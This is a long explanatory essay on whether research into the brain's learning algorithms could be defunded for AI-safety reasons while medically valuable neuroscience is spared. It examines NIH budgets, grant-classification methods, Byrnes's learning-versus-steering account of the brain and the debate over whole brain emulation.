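# Separating medically valuable neuroscience from research on the brain's learning algorithms

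## What would be cut, what would be spared, and who would decide

Much of neuroscience aims at disease, such as finding the causes of Alzheimer's, testing drugs for epilepsy, or working out why a stroke leaves one hand weak. Other neuroscientists study how a healthy brain works, and some of them focus on how it learns. A few writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, would like to delay discoveries about learning because those discoveries might help someone build a very capable AI. Hardly anyone wants to delay a cure for Alzheimer's, so the question is whether funders could hold back research on learning while still paying for research on disease.

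### What the brain's learning algorithm is

A brain's learning algorithm is the rule or set of rules by which neurons change their connections so that behaviour improves with experience. It is different from what the brain has learned. When a child learns to ride a bicycle, the skill is stored in the strengths of many connections (synapses) between her neurons, and the algorithm is whatever changed those strengths after each wobble. Presumably she learned to read by the same rule or a closely related one. Neuroscientists call the change in strength synaptic plasticity and have measured it closely at single synapses, but nobody has yet written down the full set of rules that turns it into a skill. An engineer would value the rules more than the skill, because a machine that had them might learn anything a person can, rather than only ride a bicycle.

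Three lines of research bear on this most directly. One is work on cortical learning, which studies how the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does much of perception, planning and thought, picks up patterns in what a person sees and hears. Someone who moves to Glasgow may struggle to understand people in the shops in the first week but understand nearly everything by the third month, without any lessons, because their cortex has adjusted to the accent.

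Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many connections should change, and by how much, after a success or an error. When a tennis player serves into the net, millions of synapses have contributed to the serve. Most of them did not cause the error, but the only feedback is that the ball did not go over. Programmers of artificial neural networks have a standard procedure for computing each connection's share of the error, but how the brain solves the problem is still an open question.

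Memory consolidation is the process by which a fresh, fragile memory becomes lasting, partly during sleep. A cyclist knocked unconscious in a crash may wake with no memory of the half hour before it but still remember a holiday from ten years ago in detail, because only the memory of the holiday had been consolidated. These lines of work overlap a good deal, since a cortex that learns must both assign credit and keep what it has learned, and one laboratory can easily work on all of them.

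### Why anyone would want a cut

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive work. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so anyone who understood how it learns would have a design to copy. Many AI safety researchers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AGI that reliably pursues what its makers intend (the problem of alignment), and some expect an AGI without that safeguard to kill everyone. On this view, a later AGI leaves more time for alignment research, a consideration that Byrnes (2023) puts first in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that partial knowledge is enough to do damage, because AI developers could use fragments of the brain's algorithms long before anyone had a program that truly behaves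 like a human. But it describes ordinary neuroscience as fairly unlikely to yield such fragments soon, and it argues against projects that aim to emulate a whole brain. This weakens the case for a broad cut, because ordinary neuroscience is nearly all that a public funder has to cut.

### Who pays

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. It consists of a director's office and 27 institutes and centres, most of them devoted to a disease, an organ or a stage of life (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress gave it a base budget of $47.2 billion for 2026 (Society for Neuroscience, *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, 2026). Grants that NIH itself classes as neuroscience rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, or from 17.3 to 28.4 per cent of all its grant money for outside researchers (Mesa,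 *Establishing a baseline*, 2025). Much of the neuroscience money comes through the institutes for ageing, for neurological disorders and stroke, and for mental health, all of which fund research on learning although none is named for it.

The BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013, is NIH's programme for new tools and large maps of the brain. Ten institutes run it jointly. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, Congress funds it through a line in each institute's budget and a supplement under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, with yearly amounts fixed in advance. The total has varied a good deal as a result, falling from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The 2026 bill raised it to about $429 million, according to *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* in The Transmitter, a neuroscience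 news site. But the Cures Act money stops after 2026, which removes $195 million. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked Congress to fill the gap, and that the chair of the coalition behind the letter argued that today's research leads to future medical treatments. As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap law expires on 11 December. A large cut to basic neuroscience may therefore come for reasons unrelated to AI.

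Defence and intelligence agencies also fund neuroscience. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on restoring memory after brain injury, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services, has funded the mapping of neural circuits. They often fund work alongside others. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* gives the example of the first map of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which needed three funders. Scientists at a campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, imaged the brain; an IARPA programme drove the development of the mapping tools; and the BRAIN Initiative supported the analysis.

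Charities can move fast and answer to few people. The Astera Institute, a private foundation, announced in *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* (2025) that it would spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. Two months later, in *Program Update*, its co-founder McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion to AGI research that draws on the brain. Companies are investing too. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish, which wants to model AI on the brain so that it uses far less electricity, raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. One of Flourish's neuroscientists has spoken of collecting data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain,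 which *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes with alarm.

No funder appears to have cut research on the brain's learning algorithms while sparing medically valuable neuroscience, or to have formally considered doing so. The idea is discussed in essays and on forums. In one thread, *Confusion about neuroscience/cognitive science as a danger*, a contributor proposes that scientists restrain themselves instead. Someone who found an architecture useful for AI could decline to explain its uses, and do safety research on the assumption that future systems will resemble it. Funders mostly do the opposite of cutting and support research on the brain's learning algorithms. Astera is an odd case because it is funding work on brain-inspired AGI and has also supported Byrnes while he revised *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series about why nobody yet knows how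 to make such an AGI safe.

### How a grant gets its score and its label

Scientists apply for NIH money either through a call on a particular subject or through a standing call open to most topics. A panel of other scientists reviews each application. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in force for most research grants since January 2025, the reviewers score the importance of the research and, separately, its rigour and feasibility, each from 1 (best) to 9. They also check, without scoring, whether the team and its institution have the necessary expertise and equipment. Then they give an overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a sustained and powerful influence on its field.

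The procedure has no penalty for results that would be too useful to somebody else. Reviewers consider biohazards, but only dangerous materials and procedures in the laboratory. Separate US rules on dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, deal mainly with germs and toxins. An application that credibly proposed to find the cortex's learning algorithm should score very well on importance, because the reviewers' instructions allow them to reward an advance in knowledge within the field even if it has no clear link to disease. Peer review as it stands would therefore push money towards the work that the worried writers want to slow.

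A project's peer-review score does not by itself determine whether NIH funds it, and it counts for less than it used to. About half of NIH's institutes once funded applications by a cutoff score, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. NIH ended that practice with the January 2026 funding round. Institute directors and their staff now weigh the reviews together with health priorities, the spread of topics, the distribution of grants and the money available, under a strategy that NIH (2025) presented as a way to make decisions clearer. In August 2026, NIH also proposed to tell applicants only whether their work was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed", and to keep the scores for its own staff. The Academy for Radiology & Biomedical Imaging Research's *Academy Update* (2026) described this plan as a cause of concern. A director would now have more freedom to pass over a well-reviewed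 project on cortical learning than a few years ago, and the August proposal would make it harder for the applicant to tell that this had happened. However, the official list of considerations does not include risk from AI, so the director would have to justify the decision on other grounds or persuade NIH to add it.

Since 2008 NIH has sorted the projects it funds into categories with software that searches each project's text for words and phrases and matches them to definitions written by its scientific experts. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) covers 332 of these categories. They overlap, so one project can count under several, and each includes every kind of work on its topic, from basic biology to clinical trials and health services. A study of how healthy mice remember a maze could fall under both neuroscience and a disease of memory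 if its text contains the right words. NIH says that it does not budget by category and that the totals only add up what it has already funded. Congress can therefore eliminate the BRAIN Initiative, which has its own lines in the budget, but research on learning has no such line, so someone at NIH would have to cut it grant by grant.

Whoever sorted the projects would rely on the distinction between basic research, which aims to understand normal function with no particular disease in view, and disease research, which aims to explain, prevent, diagnose or treat a named disorder. The distinction is clear by definition but harder to apply. NIH asks all applicants to state how their project bears on public health, so a sensible applicant studying normal sleep in mice will mention Alzheimer's. That stated aim may be sincere or meant to satisfy the funder, and it is often both. Laboratory methods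 do little to distinguish the two kinds of project, because both use the same animals and electrodes.

### Three senses of "separable"

People who say that learning research and disease research can be separated may mean that the grants can be told apart on paper. Two readers, working independently from an application's title, abstract and labels, would put it in the same category. This is easy in some cases. The Allen Institute, a research charity in Seattle, lists one programme on neural dynamics, with the motto "revealing the brain's hidden algorithms", and another on brain health, so its board could close either one without a dispute over which was which.

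A stronger claim is that the knowledge itself can be kept apart, so that if a funder sorted every grant correctly and stopped the ones on learning, nobody could piece together the learning algorithm from the disease research that continued. But a laboratory studying how Alzheimer's disturbs memory consolidation will record from mice that carry a gene for the disease and, for comparison, from healthy mice. The recordings from the healthy mice are data on normal consolidation, and the laboratory will publish them.

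The claim that matters most to patients is that the medical benefit lost is small relative to the risky knowledge withheld. Neither is easy to measure. The lost benefit consists of treatments that come late or never, and the withheld knowledge includes only what would not have come out anyway. If Flourish or Astera would reach a result one year after an NIH laboratory, a cut at NIH delays that result by only one year, and patients may lose a good deal of medical benefit in exchange.

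A cut can be easy to define on paper and still do great harm to medicine. Suppose a funder abolished the BRAIN Initiative because it is the largest single programme for finding out how brains work. Nobody could dispute which grants were covered, but the initiative's priorities include an atlas of the brain's cell types and the Armamentarium for Precision Brain Cell Access, which develops ways to deliver genes to chosen kinds of brain cell. The Allen Institute's $400 million brain health programme, which aims first at Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, Huntington's, ALS and Lewy body dementia, relies on the techniques that these two projects are meant to improve. *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator* (Rice, 2026) describes a programme centred on genetic medicines that depend on viral vectors (harmless viruses that carry genes into cells) and on readings of which genes are active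 in single cells. Abolishing the atlas and the Armamentarium would set back gene therapy for all five diseases and hide almost nothing about how a cortex learns. This loss is a forecast, since the Allen programme began only in June 2026 and its medicines are years off. Other parts of the initiative, such as a programme on how the brain controls behaviour, are closer to the knowledge that the worried writers have in mind, but abolishing the whole initiative to stop them would also end its work on gene-delivery tools.

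## The argument for a dividing line, and the replies

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, has tried harder than anyone to tell dangerous discoveries about the brain from harmless ones. A funder who abolishes a whole programme of brain research does not attempt this. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies its motives, and he wants scientists to understand the motives first.

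### One part learns, the other steers

Byrnes starts from the claim that most of the brain "learns from scratch", meaning that it starts out like an empty memory or an artificial neural network with random connections, and becomes useful only through experience. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he calls the parts that learn this way the Learning Subsystem and puts them at more than 90 per cent of the brain. They include the cortex, the hippocampus (which forms new memories of events), the striatum (which helps to select actions), the amygdala (which learns what to fear) and the cerebellum (which fine-tunes movement). He groups the thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex, with them.

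Newborn babies turn towards faces within hours of birth, which seems to contradict this. But the psychologists Morton and Johnson proposed in 1991 that a simple inborn circuit beneath the cortex directs the baby's gaze, and that the cortex then learns about faces through repeated exposure. Byrnes's theory requires many such circuits. He places them in the Steering Subsystem, the remaining tenth or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

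The Steering Subsystem supplies a reward function, a rule that determines how good or bad each outcome is. A child who touches a hot stove does not touch it again, because her brainstem and hypothalamus made the burn count as bad and the rest of her brain worked out what to avoid. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes traces every human desire back to this reward function, including the desires for friendship and justice. He cites the discovery of small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive aggression, parenting and sociability. He also argues that MuZero, a game-playing program, would make random moves forever if every outcome earned it zero, and would never start fighting for justice. The rodent work is good evidence about parenting in mice. Extending it to a human sense of justice is a long extrapolation, though Byrnes fully expects it to hold.

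The next step is that scientists can understand either part without the other. To study how a rat learns from reward, an experimenter needs only one thing the rat likes and one it dislikes, such as cheese and electric shocks. The experimenter doesn't have to know what else the rat's brain treats as rewarding, or why. Byrnes's impression, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none directly about what its reward function is.

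This imbalance worries Byrnes. Programmers who had copied the learning algorithm would still have to write a reward function, and they could write anything they liked. Nobody knows which reward function would make the resulting AGI care whether people live or die, and he expects a wrong choice to produce one that doesn't. He therefore wants research on human social instincts to speed up and research on the learning algorithm to wait. Like many AI safety researchers, he supports differential technological development, the principle that people can influence the order in which discoveries arrive and should try to get the protective ones first.

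### The ratings

The *Conclusion* post lists eight open problems and rates each out of five stars. Working out the circuits behind human social instincts gets five. Unravelling the details of the brain's learning algorithms, which is not on the list, gets "negative 5 stars". The January 2026 revision keeps that rating and the reason for it, which is that people should learn whether and how they can use a brain-like AGI safely long before they can build one. The revised list also includes a programme on designing reward functions for AI, which gets four stars, or five if the work is aimed squarely at alignment.

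Byrnes mentions the negative rating while discussing a different programme, which would check whether his own account of the brain is true. He gives that programme only three stars, partly because some of the checking would come too close to the details he wants left alone. Someone who took his advice would therefore be slow to test the premise it rests on. He acknowledges that nobody has yet written a careful analysis of his neuroscience, and says that if it is wrong, readers should throw out the whole series.

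Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about that premise. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says its likely supporters include Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the cortex and published a new theory of its learning in 2026, and Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, two entrepreneurs who have long tried to build AI modelled on the cortex. He lists Joshua Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science as opponents, along with most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who think that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the two-part picture "a remarkable synthesis", but its author had been thinking along similar lines since 2016. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador took nearly the opposite view in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). He argued that most animal behaviour comes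 from wiring that the genome lays down before birth, and that animals learn fast because of it.

The answer affects how much a dividing line could achieve. If the cortex really starts from nothing, hiding its learning rule would withhold most of what an engineer would need. If Zador is right, an engineer who had the rule would still lack the brain's innate head start, so publishing the rule would be less dangerous and suppressing it would improve safety less.

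Byrnes also warns against treating every change in the brain as a sign of the learning algorithm. Synapses change in the hypothalamus too, but he compares many of those changes to a video game keeping track of a player's health, which involves storing a new number but not learning how to do anything. A funder who searched grant applications for the word "plasticity" would therefore flag some of the work on innate drives that Byrnes most wants to encourage.

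### What Byrnes says about patients

He says very little about medical benefit. His stars measure only value for AGI safety, so his rating of minus five stars does not mean that he weighed the medical benefit of learning research and found it too small. Elsewhere in the series, he tells neuroscientists who are trying to cure diseases to "Have at it". He then teases the others, saying that they promise cures in their NIH applications although everyone knows they really want to solve fascinating problems.

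He would evidently spare disease research, but the joke's distinction between scientists rests on motive, which a funder cannot see. Even if a funder could see motives, they would be a poor guide to what a laboratory will find, because an Alzheimer's laboratory that records from healthy mice may unintentionally discover how normal memories last.

Byrnes has not asked any funder to cut anything. He has called the details of the cortical algorithm the very last thing he hopes anyone figures out about the brain, but he admits that nearly everyone in computational neuroscience is trying to figure them out and that he cannot stop them. So he writes about the subject as little as he can and promotes safer topics.

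A funder would also be starting late. In the discussion below *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes observes that scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, many of them funded by small grants to single laboratories. If the data needed to work out the algorithm are mostly in print, the remaining work is interpreting them. That takes a clever theorist and a computer, and so little money that a funder has hardly any to withhold.

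### Judging research by its goal

In that 2026 essay, TsviBT reaches a different dividing line. To emulate a whole brain, researchers would need good models of many things, from the shapes of neurons to the slow changes in gene activity that alter how a cell behaves over hours. They would get some of these models years before others. In the meantime, they would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the incomplete brain model until it performed well.

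The essay's main concern is that this training could produce components that work but aren't the ones humans have, since those are much easier to find. The patched model might match a person for thirty seconds, then become more alien while remaining very capable. By this reasoning, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be wonderful, but solving between 5 and 95 per cent of them would be quite bad, since AI companies could use the incomplete model.

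The task's difficulty is also why the author is fairly relaxed about ordinary neuroscience. In the comments, the author objects only to neuroscience that makes the brain's algorithms noticeably less obscure, and says general neuroscience "seems great", especially if it might show how to raise human intelligence.

This makes a broad cut look unwise even to someone who accepts that the danger is real. Suppose, for illustration, that each ordinary grant on learning has one chance in 100,000 of giving AI developers something they could use. A funder who stopped a thousand such grants would prevent about a one per cent chance of that happening, and lose everything else the grants would have found. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone might accept that loss, but would do better to stop one well-funded emulation project, which has a far higher chance of producing something usable and, for the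 next decade or so, probably less to offer patients.

The author admits being unsure which kinds of research bring an emulation closer. Judging a project by its goal avoids this problem, because a project that succeeds in emulating a human must have produced dangerous pieces on the way, whatever methods it used. A funder that judged projects by subject would need the knowledge the author lacks, because it would have to predict whether a study of inhibitory cells in the mouse cortex, for example, would matter to AI.

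Byrnes agrees that emulation projects are harmful by default but finds the argument too general. He wants to ask what each project would enable and what people could learn from it, and on that basis he is enthusiastic about some kinds of brain mapping. The author doubts that anyone can answer such questions well enough. People have often said they were accepting a little extra danger for a lot of extra safety, and in the author's view the results have been bad, partly because grantmakers could not tell good proposals from harmful ones. The author compares them to used car buyers who should shop elsewhere because they cannot recognise a good deal, even though there is probably one on the lot. Byrnes replies that people still have to look at the actual argument for each project, and that speeding up AGI should count heavily against a project without automatically ruling it out.

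The used-car argument is persuasive about projects promoted mainly for AI safety, because a funder that rejects them all loses few other benefits. But it rules out too much when applied to learning research in general. If a funder can't tell dangerous studies from harmless ones and refuses everything doubtful, it refuses a large share of the work on memory disorders.

The two also disagree about whether the safe half of Byrnes's division is worth having. The author accepts that research on reward functions is probably safe but predicts that it will fail, partly because it is safe. The author argues that giving a mind good values requires understanding how those values hold up as the mind changes itself, which requires studying the core of intelligence. If so, a funder could still keep the learning algorithm secret for a while, but could not use that time to solve alignment by studying the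 hypothalamus. Byrnes thinks this standard is too strict. He notes that each generation of humans hands the world to the next without any theory of how values will hold up, and he would settle for an AGI with a good disposition.

### Could the brain's algorithms make AI safer?

Some neuroscientists want to study the brain's learning algorithms because of the risk from AI. Patrick Mineault and fourteen colleagues, including Zador, argue that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, handle unfamiliar situations well, explore the world safely, understand what other people mean and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and its learning algorithms. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), their paper, therefore recommends, among other things, copying how the brain represents what it sees, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, and using the methods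 of neuroscience to find out what goes on inside an artificial network.

Their case gives a funder some reason not to treat research on cortical learning as purely hazardous. A self-driving car that recognises a stop sign half covered in snow is safer than one that does not. But it is also a better car, which weakens the argument, because most of the qualities praised in the roadmap are useful to anyone building AI, whether or not they care about safety.

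Byrnes has complained for years about a related mistake, in which a researcher publishes knowledge because it is necessary for alignment, without noticing that it is also necessary for building AGI. Someone would have to discover it before AGI arrived anyway, so publishing it early only brings AGI closer. This objection applies well to the brain's general method of learning. It applies much less to the roadmap's proposals for looking inside artificial networks, because companies can build a powerful network without understanding it. A dividing line that excluded research on cortical learning could leave those proposals in place.

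Byrnes adds that the researchers he considers most dangerous already describe their work as good for safety, using terms such as "robustness" and "controllability", and that most of them believe it. A funder that exempted learning research whose proponents promised it would make AI safer should therefore expect many researchers to make that promise sincerely.

### Does AI need the brain?

Everything so far assumes that AI developers would use the brain's learning algorithm if they had it. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers argued that developers would. They wrote that neuroscience had long driven progress in AI, and that AI would need more neuroscience to match how animals move around and interact with the physical world.

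The past decade offers evidence to the contrary. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, owe most of their progress to more computing power, more data and engineering that took little from recent neuroscience. One commenter on the emulation essay doubts that brain research will help much with AI capabilities or safety, because AI not inspired by the brain is advancing so fast. The essayist also has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to how little neuroscience has understood so far. If that is right, a real breakthrough in neuroscience could still advance AI.

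Byrnes thinks language models lack something the brain has. He argues that they have mastered what people already know but are much worse at figuring out what nobody has figured out. His test is whether an AI could, without human help, found a company and build it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. In January 2026 he estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, and added that it might be less or more. If a system developed from today's language models reaches superintelligence first, cutting research on the brain's learning algorithms will have delayed treatments without protecting anyone.

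Even if Byrnes is right about what language models lack, a neuroscience funder controls only one route to it. He calls an AGI brain-like if it uses the brain's methods, whether its designers copied them or reinvented them. AI researchers are already looking for new learning algorithms. They have plenty of money and don't need animal experiments, so the most NIH could do is stop helping them.

### Where the diseases are

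Byrnes's line separates the brain regions that learn from the regions that steer, which makes it tempting to use as a funding rule. A funder might stop funding basic research on the learning regions and keep paying for research on the steering regions. The table shows which disorders would fall on each side.

| Region | Role in Byrnes's picture | Disorders that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Learns | Alzheimer's, epilepsy, schizophrenia, loss of speech after a stroke |
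| Hippocampus | Learns | Alzheimer's, temporal lobe epilepsy |
| Striatum | Learns | Parkinson's, Huntington's, schizophrenia, addiction |
| Amygdala | Learns | Post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety disorders |
| Cerebellum | Learns | Ataxias, in which people lose coordination |
| Hypothalamus | Steers | Inherited forms of obesity, narcolepsy, some hormone disorders |
| Brainstem | Steers | Parkinson's, some disorders of sleep and breathing |

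Most of the best-known brain diseases affect the learning side, as expected given that it makes up nine tenths of the brain. Alzheimer's damages the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex early, which is why patients often forget recent conversations before their childhood. Among adult epilepsies that start in one part of the brain, the most common form usually begins in or near the hippocampus. In schizophrenia, the striatum releases too much dopamine, a chemical messenger, and most drugs for the disorder work by blocking dopamine's effects.

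The steering side matters to medicine as well. Obesity affects more than a billion people. Some rare inherited cases result from faults in the hypothalamic circuit that senses how much fat the body has stored. Semaglutide (Wegovy) reduces appetite partly by acting on the hypothalamus and brainstem. People with the main form of narcolepsy have lost a small group of hypothalamic cells that keep healthy people awake. The discovery of this loss led to a new class of sleeping pill that blocks the messenger those cells release.

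Parkinson's research falls on both sides of the line. The disease kills cells in the midbrain that supply dopamine to the striatum, and without that dopamine patients become slow and stiff. In healthy animals, the same cells release a burst of dopamine when a reward is better than expected, and most neuroscientists think the striatum learns from these bursts. Someone who records from these cells to find out why they die is therefore also recording from part of the brain's learning machinery.

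A rule based on regions would therefore do great damage to medicine, and Byrnes has not proposed one. He gives a negative rating to research on how the learning algorithm works, and most research on diseases of the cortex does not address that question. A biochemist can study why a tangled protein kills cortical neurons without studying how those neurons learn. The two kinds of research are harder to separate for disorders in which learning itself goes wrong, such as addiction. Cocaine floods the striatum with dopamine and strengthens the connections that make a former user crave the drug when he passes the corner where he used to buy it. To treat him, a researcher might want to know how those connections grew strong, which Byrnes rates at minus five, and also why the brain treats the drug as good, which is close to a question he rates at five. An addiction laboratory could easily propose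 to study both in the same application.

The research Byrnes recommends conflicts less with medicine. He estimates that the steering regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that scientists carefully characterise about ten of them each year. At that pace, even 2,000 groups would take two centuries. A funder who sped up this work for the sake of AI safety would also learn more about hunger and sleep, without having to cut any epilepsy grants.

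## Grant portfolio studies: can learning research be told apart on paper?

A funder who wanted to hold back research on the brain's learning algorithm would first have to find the grants that pay for it. NIH already sorts its grants and the resulting papers by topic or disease, by the species in the experiment, and by closeness to medical use, but none of these systems has a category for learning algorithms.

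Two hypothetical studies examine how a normal brain learns. In the first, a laboratory trims some of a mouse's whiskers and records how the synapses in its cortex change over the following weeks. In the second, healthy students learn a list of word pairs in the evening, sleep in the laboratory and take a test in the morning. Neither study involves a patient, and someone who shared Byrnes's worries might want to stop both.

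### Sorting by the applicant's words

The software that assigns NIH's spending categories uses text written by the applicant. According to slides on the National Academies website, it processes a project's title, abstract, statement of public health relevance and specific aims (a summary of the planned work, which NIH does not publish). It uses a thesaurus to count how often each concept occurs, then scores how well the project matches each category.

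The mouse study would count as neuroscience. It might also count as stroke research if the abstract discussed stroke at enough length. That would be reasonable, since recovery from a stroke also relies on changes in the cortex. The students' experiment would probably count under neuroscience and sleep, and could also count under Alzheimer's with the right wording in the abstract. In its FAQ, NIH warns that the categorization process "relies solely on the clarity and specificity of the text" and that researchers may disagree with the categories their projects appear in.

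NIH adds a project's full cost to every category it matches. In NIH's own hypothetical example, a study of depression in older men with diabetes counts under depression, ageing, mental health and diabetes. If that study cost $500,000, it would add $2 million to the four totals combined. Other projects are listed under too few categories. Research on the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most drugs out of the brain, matters for treating cancer and infections, but NIH says such a project might not appear under every disease it helps with. A rule that spared only grants with a disease label would cut some of this research.

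A study's label can also depend on which institute funds it. NIH reports all spending by the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and only that spending, as drug abuse research. A study of how the striatum learns from reward would therefore count as drug abuse research if that institute funded it, but not if the mental health institute did.

These labels arrive too late to guide a funding decision, because NIH assigns them in bulk once a year, typically months after it awards the grants (Ross 2026, *Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants*). Ross has added predicted categories to Grant Witness, an independent database of grants, and NIH could presumably make similar predictions for applications. The official totals also need care, because NIH changed its method for the 2025 financial year to reduce double counting, and some categories appear to have shrunk when spending on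 them did not (NIH 2026). NIH included category figures in a May post about its commitment to fundamental research, then took them down after further review (NIH 2026).

### Sorting by species

Papers are easier to compare than grants because the National Library of Medicine gives each paper standard subject headings. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, used these headings to sort 20 million articles by whether they concerned humans, animals, or cells and molecules. An article could fall into more than one group. About 43 per cent concerned only humans, and 19 per cent fitted none of the groups.

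Weber checked the result against an older method that classified whole journals as basic or clinical. On a scale from 0 (clinical) to 1 (basic), articles about humans alone scored 0.125 and articles about cells and molecules alone scored 0.911. The split therefore works fairly well for large collections of papers but is less reliable for a single paper. Weber acknowledged that the mappings "are not perfect".

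NIH now uses a finer version that counts fractions, so a paper with one human heading and three animal headings is 25 per cent human. The definitions in NIH's *Human Animal and Molecular Cellular Scores* allow a rough estimate of the two invented studies' scores. For the mouse paper, "Mice" counts as an animal term and "Neurons" as a cell term, so its human score is zero. For the students' paper, "Humans" and "Young Adult" count as human and the headings for memory and sleep do not count at all, so it scores 100 per cent human, the same as a trial of an Alzheimer's drug in patients. *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program* notes that Weber's triangle puts all human research into one category.

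A funder who stopped all research with a human score of zero, on the grounds that it was basic research, would stop the mouse study but keep the experiment with students, even though that experiment directly studies memory consolidation. The same rule would stop many tests of Alzheimer's drugs in mice. The funder could exempt those tests by also checking the separate list of disease headings, but the experiment with students would still look like clinical research.

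### Sorting by likely use in the clinic

The Approximate Potential to Translate estimates how likely a paper is to be cited by a clinical trial or guideline. According to NIH, a quarter of papers with a score of 0.25 are eventually cited in this way. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues built the program that produces the score, and described it in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (2019). They gave it 22 facts about each paper: how often other papers cite it, six facts about its subject headings, and 15 about the headings of the papers that cite it.

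With two years of citations to work from, the program was right 84 per cent of the time. A program that always predicted "no" would be right about four times in five, because fewer than one research article in five gets a clinical citation within 20 years. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of clinically cited papers that the program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The program's F1 score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

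The mouse paper would probably start with a low score, and the students' paper would probably score higher. Hutchins and colleagues found that 14.1 per cent of papers with no human headings received a clinical citation within 20 years, compared with 30.4 per cent of papers with only human headings. They called the papers with no human headings "fundamental", but said they chose the label for convenience and not to judge the goals of the science. Neither paper could have a score when the scientists applied for money, because the program needs data on which papers cite the published one.

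Clinical citations are also an uncertain guide to medical value. Fourteen clinical articles had cited the 1971 paper that led to a Nobel Prize for discovering the brain's positioning system in and around the hippocampus. None had cited any of the four 1984 papers behind the prize for the workings of the body clock. A funder who treated a lack of clinical citations as proof of no medical use would have dismissed the body clock research.

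### How much basic research is there?

Scientists have complained for years that NIH is turning away from basic research, and three analyses partly support them. In 2014 Story Landis, then director of the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), reported that the number of basic grants the institute awarded had declined gradually but significantly between 1997 and 2012. According to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America, the number fell because scientists submitted fewer basic applications, not because of peer review, where basic applications did better than applied ones.

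In the *National Advisory Neurological Disorders and Stroke Director's Report*, Landis's successor, Koroshetz (2016), divided NINDS grants by purpose into "basic/basic", basic but related to a disease, translational (work that turns findings into treatments) and clinical. The whisker experiment would belong in the "basic/basic" group, while the same experiment in mice with a mutation that causes epilepsy would count as disease-related. The institute's existing split between research on normal function and research on disease helps to draw a dividing line, but "basic/basic" is too broad a category because it also includes studies of how neurons pump out sodium, which people worried about AI have no reason to stop.

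Busse, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation at the National Institutes of Health*, examined 2,234,898 applications and awards from 1986 to 2017 and about 2.3 million papers. They measured how clinical the papers were, mainly by the share of their subject headings that concerned humans and by whether PubMed, the main index of medical papers, listed them as clinical trials, studies or guidelines. NIH-funded research became more clinical by both measures. They did not label any of the applications, awards or papers as basic.

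Busse and colleagues link this to how NIH invites applications. The traditional NIH grant, the R01, supports one scientist's project, usually on a subject the scientist chooses. The number of calls for other kinds of grant on subjects NIH chose rose more than twentyfold, and these calls used more and more human terms, while the text of R01 calls hardly changed. To see whether science elsewhere had moved the same way, the team compared 302,138 NIH-funded papers with 308,086 papers from Europe, Asia and Australia that NIH had not funded. Human headings and the likelihood of clinical citation had risen specifically among NIH's papers, but by the end the share of clinical articles was the same in both groups. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the calls caused the shift, partly because the papers were already becoming more clinical in the late 1980s, before electronic records of the calls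 begin.

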